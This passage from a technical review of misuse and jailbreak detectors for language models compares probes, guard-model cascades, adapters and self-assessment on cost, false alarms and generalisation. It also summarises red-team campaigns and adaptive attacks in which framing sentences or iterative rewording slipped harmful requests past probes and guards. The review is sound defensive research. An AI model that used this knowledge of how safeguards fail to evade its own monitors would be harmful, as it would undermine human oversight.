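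This correlation covers all scores, including those on attacks that both detectors handle correctly, so it is only indirect evidence about errors. A detector's scores can also correlate weakly with others just because they are noisy. Noise is an unlikely explanation here, because the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller guard model. The combined detector's success is stronger evidence that the two detectors make different mistakes.

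Results from the Gemini cascade also support this, but only tentatively, because the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues found that sending more prompts to the larger classifier lowered the error rate up to a point, then raised it, as one would expect if the probe is right about some prompts that the larger classifier gets wrong.

It is less clear where the difference comes from. The probe differs from the Haiku guard model in its design, but it also uses the activations of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A guard model fine-tuned from Sonnet might complement Haiku equally well. Cunningham and colleagues had such a model, which they used to label the training data, but they did not include it in this comparison.

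### Computation and refusals in production

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe scores each exchange while the model writes, and a score above a threshold sends the exchange to a guard model fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score then combines both:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard.

The probe therefore still has a say after it has passed an exchange on. In an ordinary cascade, the second stage decides alone.

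In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the researchers counted all flagged queries and do not say how many were harmful.

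The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues had people test. Computation is shown relative to the previous generation. A serious weakness is a single attack method that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
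| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with Haiku guard model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this. A factor of three comes from the newer Haiku model and more efficient software. In the cascade of two guard models, the smaller one read all the traffic with a third of the computation Haiku would need, and Haiku read about 10 percent of it. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation for Haiku to read everything. Putting the probe in front reduces this to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

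In the offline tests, a similar pair stopped more attacks than the Haiku guard model alone while using a hundredth of the computation, which corresponds to escalating about 1 percent of exchanges. At the 5.5 percent escalation rate seen in production, the pair uses about an eighteenth of the computation.

Anthropic's estimate of 1 percent extra computation assumes that the served model is Claude Opus 4. The same guard model would add a larger percentage if the served model were smaller.

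The refusal rate is also less of an improvement than the headline comparison suggests. It is much lower than the original Constitutional Classifiers' 0.38 percent, but slightly higher than that of the two systems just before it. Those figures come from the first week of deployment rather than a shadow trial, so a difference of 0.014 percentage points may not mean much. In another published abstract of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade of two guard models as the production system and probes as only an exploratory addition.

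### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and could earn up to $35,000. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. It did not produce answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so by the researchers' definition nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The new system had the lowest rate of the four, at one weakness in 198,000 attempts, but testers found too few weaknesses to rank the systems. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two guard models, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, and would find one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers often try many variations of one idea, so the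 true uncertainty is larger.

The model served to testers also changed between campaigns, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade of two guard models, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. The samples and guides probably put the later systems at a disadvantage, because better-informed testers should find more weaknesses.

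Whether testing turns up a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found none in the cascade of two guard models either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper reports nothing similar for the system with the probe.

A cautious conclusion is that the new system is roughly as hard to break as its predecessors and uses far less computation. That is still a strong result, because the testers attacked the live system and could adapt to its refusals. But they could not see the probe's scores or the model's activations, and the results do not show how well the probe would have resisted attacks alone.

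### The missing comparison with intermediate designs

These tests don't include retrained layers, adapters, side networks or non-linear heads. Cunningham and colleagues mention their earlier work on retrained layers only as related research. There, one retrained layer was usually a better first stage than a probe, except when the computation budget was very small. But those probes were trained without the new loss or the new data, so a retrained layer might no longer outperform a probe trained with both.

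In production, the whole system adds about 1 percent to the computation of Claude Opus 4, whereas one retrained layer in the earlier 40-layer example adds 2.5 percent, not counting any guard model. A retrained layer that replaced the probe would have to be accurate enough to justify the extra computation, for instance by causing fewer false alarms on science questions.

An intermediate design, such as a retrained layer, could also replace the guard model. In the 40-layer example, applying a retrained layer to 5.5 percent of traffic would add only about 0.14 percent more computation, provided that the operator kept the activations it needs. But the layer would use activations from the same model as the probe, so if the pair works because its members rely on different language models, that benefit would be lost. Training one retrained layer on the same exchanges and trying it in both positions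 would test whether this is the case.

### What Anthropic deploys in 2026

Anthropic has since extended the design from weapons to cyberattacks. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, a probe on the model's activations screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language-model classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of known jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated red-teaming, with an emphasis on long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

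If the card's wording is exact, this probe filters by topic. That would make it more like the systems OpenAI described in 2025, which used a fast classifier to detect biology and a slower one to judge the content. Cunningham and colleagues had said that their first stage differed from OpenAI's approach by focusing on jailbreaks.

On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead of the user getting a refusal. This makes false alarms less disruptive, and Anthropic accepts more of them. It says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless work and trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, calls that model's cyber safeguards comparably robust to Fable 5.1's. It also describes a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works on false positives. Cybersecurity therefore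 has a problem similar to the one with benign science requests, and Anthropic had not solved it eight months after the January paper.

Deployed classifiers also need updates. After someone reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, although the company judged that the technique had exposed no dangerous new capability.

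Software errors can also cause failures that have nothing to do with accuracy, and Cunningham and colleagues had warned that such errors can work as jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams.

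Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run a detector that reuses more of the served model than a probe does. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). As with Activated LoRA, the conversation is already in the KV cache, so only the instruction and the assessment need computation. Unlike Activated LoRA, this method uses the served model as the classifier, without an adapter.

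On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may miss new kinds of misuse. The false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the January system flagged. A rate that high is acceptable for finding conversations to review but not for blocking requests. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that the existing real-time safeguards still block requests and that self-assessment does not.

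A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2 percent. It also describes a test in which researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. The detector still caught nearly as many cases of the missing type, including 80 to 90 percent or more of the fraud. This is more direct evidence about unfamiliar harms than any test of the probe and guard model. But in a trial of real-time blocking, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent. The attackers could see which messages the system blocked and keep rewording them until one got through.

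## Tests on other datasets, other topics and attacked prompts

Attackers who can keep rewording blocked messages are a much harder test for a detector than a batch of unfamiliar benchmark prompts, though researchers describe both as tests of generalization. The inputs a detector meets in use can differ from its training data in at least four ways:

- In a *new dataset*, the prompts come from another source. The kinds of harm may be familiar, but the style, the share of harmful prompts and the annotators' idea of harm can all change.
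- A *new topic* is a kind of harm that the training data lacked, such as fraud for a detector trained on weapons.
- A *new jailbreak family* hides familiar requests behind an unfamiliar disguise.
- In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker tries prompts against this particular detector and keeps the ones it misses.

A detector that does well on one of these tests can fail another. One that relies on the vocabulary of biological weapons can do well on another collection of bioweapons prompts and miss every request for help with fraud. One that recognizes plain requests on any topic can miss the same requests in a cipher. One that flags any odd-looking text may stop a new jailbreak family but block harmless prompts from a new dataset. Even if a detector catches 99 percent of prompts from a new jailbreak family, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at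 least one through.

Most out-of-distribution tests of these designs, including SIREN's tests on reasoning traces, used new datasets. Tests on new topics are the least common. The self-assessment experiment, which left fraud or cyberattacks out of the training data, is one of the few.

### LR-GUARD on three datasets

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained their detector, LR-GUARD, separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. LR-GUARD is a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It adds 32 trained tokens after the prompt, with eight for a harmless reading of the request, eight for a harmful one and 16 for comparing them. Training adjusts the activations at these positions to match those of a teacher model that writes out the same three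 steps. Because LR-GUARD doesn't write them out, it reaches a verdict in 70 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 9.4 seconds for the teacher.

LR-GUARD shares no computation with a served model. Its instruction comes before the user's prompt and its adapter is active from the first token, so its activations differ from the served model's throughout. A second adapter reconstructs the reasoning on request. It reuses the guard's KV cache, but this saves computation only within the guard. As with LoRA-Guard, sharing weights with a served Llama 3.1 8B would save memory but still require a second full pass.

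The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test set, the versions trained on other datasets score 6 to 15 points below the version trained on that dataset. Error rates from one of the runs suggest that the Aegis version's low F1 on ToxicChat, 70.4, comes mainly from false alarms rather than missed harm. The Aegis version caught 86 percent of ToxicChat's harmful prompts and flagged 4.4 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 90 percent and 16 percent on Aegis itself. Harmful prompts are so rare in ToxicChat that false alarms still made up 40 percent of all flags. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 90 on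 ToxicChat and 87 on Aegis. Training on ToxicChat left recall almost unchanged, at 85 percent, but reduced the false positive rate to 1.4 percent.

The WildGuardMix version scored 82.3 on Aegis, but it flagged 40 percent of Aegis's harmless prompts, compared with 6 percent of those in WildGuardMix. The ToxicChat version made the opposite error, missing 37 percent of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Different labelling rules could cause both kinds of error. A new threshold might correct some of the errors, but an operator needs labelled examples from the new source to choose one.

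These results give some support to the idea that a large underlying model helps on new data. Two of the researchers had earlier trained LEG, a lightweight guard, on each of the same datasets. LR-GUARD beat the larger version of LEG by an average of 2.2 points on familiar data and 3.4 on unfamiliar data. However, the gaps range from 0.4 to 7.6 points, and the guards differ in training method as well as size.

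The version trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 97.9 on WildJailbreak. It caught 96.7 percent of the attacks and flagged 9 percent of the harmless prompts. These figures are more useful than the F1, because the reported precision and error rates imply that about 90 percent of the test prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 95. The result is good, but WildJailbreak probably doesn't test a new jailbreak family, because largely the same researchers built both datasets.

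### Learning the source instead of the harm

If the harmful training prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, a detector can get a low training loss by learning to tell the collections apart, and may need only length, punctuation or typical phrasing to do so. A random split into training and test data cannot reveal this, because the same cues work in both sets.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests how well linear probes on four language models work on datasets they were not trained on. It uses 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, leaving out one at a time for testing. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Probes could raise their scores in the mixed test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, and a classifier trained to do this was right 96.6 percent of the time. Between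 28 and 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

A simpler check is to test whether a probe's scores separate two collections of harmless text. If the scores reflected only harm, the AUROC would be about 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran this check on two linear probes for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training.

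| Test | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |

The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The middle-layer probe did detect harm, but its score also depended heavily on a prompt's source or topic. The check can't separate the effects of source and topic, because two collections usually differ in both. Either way, users can have harmless prompts blocked. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold to block about 1 percent of a collection of ordinary instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, whose topics match those of the harmful ones.

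*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that only sound harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work well on another. The probes clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set.

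Some evidence also suggests that probes transfer well. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), linear directions fitted on AdvBench kept an AUROC of at least 0.94 on harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, across 12 models. The harmless prompts in these tests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, they also differed in form. XSTest, for example, consists mostly of questions, while the harmful sets contain mostly commands. The result is also compatible with the false alarms, because if all the scores in a new dataset rise together, AUROC stays the same while the old threshold flags far more harmless prompts.

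A larger head would not necessarily help with this confound. When a prompt's source predicts its label, training rewards any detector for learning the source, and a non-linear head can learn subtler signs of it than a linear probe. That may be why the polynomial classifier's gains mostly vanished between validation and test data. But Meyoyan and Del Corro's attention head lost less performance than simpler pooling on a new dataset, so extra capacity isn't always harmful. Training on harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic and style would remove the shortcut for every design.

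### Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) varied the number of trained weights while holding almost everything else fixed. They used two 400-million-parameter language models from the Ettin suite, an encoder and a decoder with the same pretraining text and recipe. Each token can draw on the whole prompt in the encoder, but only on earlier tokens in the decoder. A low-rank adapter trains 8.1 million weights, and full fine-tuning trains 396 million. Both methods used one pass over the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, in the same order for a given random seed, with 9 to 15 runs per configuration. The detectors are small separate guards, so the study provides evidence about training but not about sharing computation with the model they guard.

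The researchers first audited the dataset and found that 219 of the 1,964 published test prompts also appear in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. They removed the overlap before testing. Scores reported on the published split without this step may be slightly inflated.

Alderete and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless ones. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat the adapter by 2 to 3 points whenever the models were trained only on labels. They then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the encoder. With those rates, the adapter scored 84.5 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1, so training about 50 times as many weights brought no benefit on familiar data. This makes it more plausible that learning-rate tuning explains the ladder's small lead over the full-size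 guard in Apple's study.

Switching the *task format* (how the detector gives its answer) from a classification head to a generated "safe" or "unsafe" changed accuracy by less than a point. Training the decoder to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points for the adapter and 1.3 points for full fine-tuning. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can help only by changing what the model learns during training. In use, an operator can stop the model after the verdict and avoid any extra computation.

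To find out why training on reasons helps, the researchers replaced the reasons in the adapter's training data. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60 percent of the gain, so part of the benefit depends on content specific to the prompt. The 4-point gain may be too high, because the verdict-only adapter improved by 1.7 points when they halved its learning rate.

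The next table shows how some of the detectors, trained at the conventional learning rates, performed on new data. Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose chat model, received only written instructions. The first three columns give balanced accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Detector | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder head, adapter | 82.6 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 37.9% |
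| Encoder head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 27.1% |
| Decoder verdict, adapter | 78.7 | 76.8 | 55.7 | 66.0% |
| Decoder verdict and reason, adapter | 82.7 | 84.5 | 69.0 | 29.1% |
| Decoder verdict and reason, full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 34.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, instructions only | 76.8 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.6% |

The trained detectors did about as well as Ministral on ToxicChat, which contains real chat traffic. They all did worse than Ministral on WildJailbreak's synthetic prompts, half of which are disguised. On OR-Bench, they flagged at least ten times as many harmless prompts as Ministral did. A higher threshold would not solve this, because the detectors with classification heads still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as Ministral when Alderete and colleagues set them to catch the same number of harmful prompts.

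They also found that writing prompts in capital letters lowered the trained detectors' accuracy by 8 to 23 points, while changes to spacing and quotation marks had little effect. Capital letters don't change a prompt's meaning, so a detector that had learned to recognize harm should not be so sensitive to them.

Full fine-tuning of the encoder did better than the adapter on all the new datasets. The learning rate is at least as likely an explanation as extra capacity, because the comparison used the rate at which the adapter was poorly tuned. Adding reasons brought a larger improvement on WildJailbreak, 13 points, without adding capacity to the adapter. Ministral, a larger model, wrote the reasons, so the small decoder may have learned some of its judgement.

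Ministral's lead could come from its size, from the absence of safety fine-tuning on one narrow dataset, or from having seen the test prompts in pretraining. Alderete and colleagues can't separate these explanations. LR-GUARD shows that training need not cause so many false alarms, since the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged only 4 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. LR-GUARD has 20 times as many parameters as the Ettin detectors, which suggests that size matters, but this is only a hint because its training data also differ and XSTest is not OR-Bench. Anthropic's one-layer classifier, which did better on attacks than its validation loss suggested, is another hint that size matters.

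### When attackers search for prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked their probes. Their search program placed sentences from a pool of 30 fluent framing sentences before a harmful request. In each of 30 rounds it kept 24 candidates, favouring those most likely to make Vicuna begin a compliant answer. When the target included a probe, the program also favoured prompts that the probe let through.

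The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 attacked ones. The attacked prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average, and even the highest score, −10.5, was below the threshold of −5.2. The attack succeeded in 73 percent of attempts with the probe and 74 percent without any safeguard.

Most of this failure probably didn't require attacks adapted to the probe. A further test collected 800 prompts from searches against undefended Vicuna and each of seven safeguards. The middle-layer probe blocked only 30 of them, although just 100 came from the search against it. Framing sentences chosen to fool Vicuna or another safeguard usually fooled the probe too. An unfamiliar jailbreak family had already defeated the probe before anyone optimized against its score.

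Llama 2 7B refuses much more readily, and its results show that a block rate can be misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. These were the requests for which the search had found no prompt that evaded the probe. Without any safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of these 48, so the probe was mostly stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway.

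A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters did far better on Vicuna, reducing attack success to 3 percent. In a second campaign, however, a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading Vicuna's replies got harmful answers past the guard in 19 percent of attempts, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. It could rephrase a request until the guard classified it as harmless, whereas the framing sentences left the request unchanged. The type of attack mattered even more for a filter that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is. It blocked every prompt with a computer-generated suffix and none of the fluent ones.

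The study doesn't include a non-linear head, so it can't show whether extra capacity would have prevented the probe's failure. That depends on how the framing sentences change the activations. If they move harmful prompts into the harmless range only along the probe's direction, a larger head could use other directions, given suitable training data. If they make the activations indistinguishable from those of harmless prompts, no head on that layer could separate the two. The guard's success on the same prompts shows that the text still contained evidence of harm, but the guard processed the text with its own weights, so its success doesn't show that the probed model's activations kept that evidence.

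### Choosing a layer

The layer with the best training score may be a poor choice for new data, especially if source and label are confounded. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe, for example, was better at recognizing sources than harm.

Mitra (2026) tried to test this in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* with probes for *prefilling*, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Mitra originally claimed that probes on the earliest layers had near-perfect training scores but mostly failed on openings with unfamiliar wording, and that deeper probes tended to do better. The claim is plausible, but Mitra has since reported errors in the evaluation code and no longer considers the empirical results supported.

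Two other studies had mixed results. *TRACE* (2026) chose its detector's layer for each of three models by probe accuracy on WildGuard responses, then checked the choice on a second dataset. Each chosen layer came within 0.25 percentage points of the best one on both datasets. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes on Llama 3.1 8B recognized most harmful prompts from HarmBench at middle layers but missed more at the first and last layers. On Qwen2 7B, they missed many at every layer. That test used only 100 harmful prompts and compared them with school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

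If the pattern in Llama is common, heads that read only the last layer, such as ShieldHead, could do worse on new data than their benchmark scores suggest. SIREN avoids having to choose one layer by reading them all. But if source and label are also confounded in the validation data used to set its layer weights, it could give too much weight to the layers that best distinguish sources.

### Capacity and held-out jailbreaks

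The most direct test of extra capacity would compare a probe, a larger head and a retrained layer on the same model, leaving one jailbreak family out of training at a time. Sharma and colleagues came close to this by testing on unfamiliar transformations, but they varied the size of the underlying model and the number of trained weights together.

Among studies of activations, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) comes closest to testing misuse detectors on unfamiliar jailbreak methods. It compares linear and non-linear probes trained on nine methods and tested on a tenth, with each of the ten held out in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70 percent and often below random guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80 percent, and the non-linear probes did not find features common to all the methods. All types of probe did better on one model, a version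 of Mistral without safety fine-tuning. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether the request was harmful. A misuse detector should also flag failed jailbreaks, so the low scores may overstate how badly such a detector would do.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on a related problem, finding hidden triggers in a misaligned model. If a trigger follows a rule that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from randomness, a non-linear probe can memorize its training examples but will do no better than guessing on new ones. Jailbreaks are rarely that irregular. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks reused the same 30 sentences, a pattern that a detector could learn from examples. A test with held-out families would be needed to show whether a larger head would recognize a differently worded frame or only those sentences.
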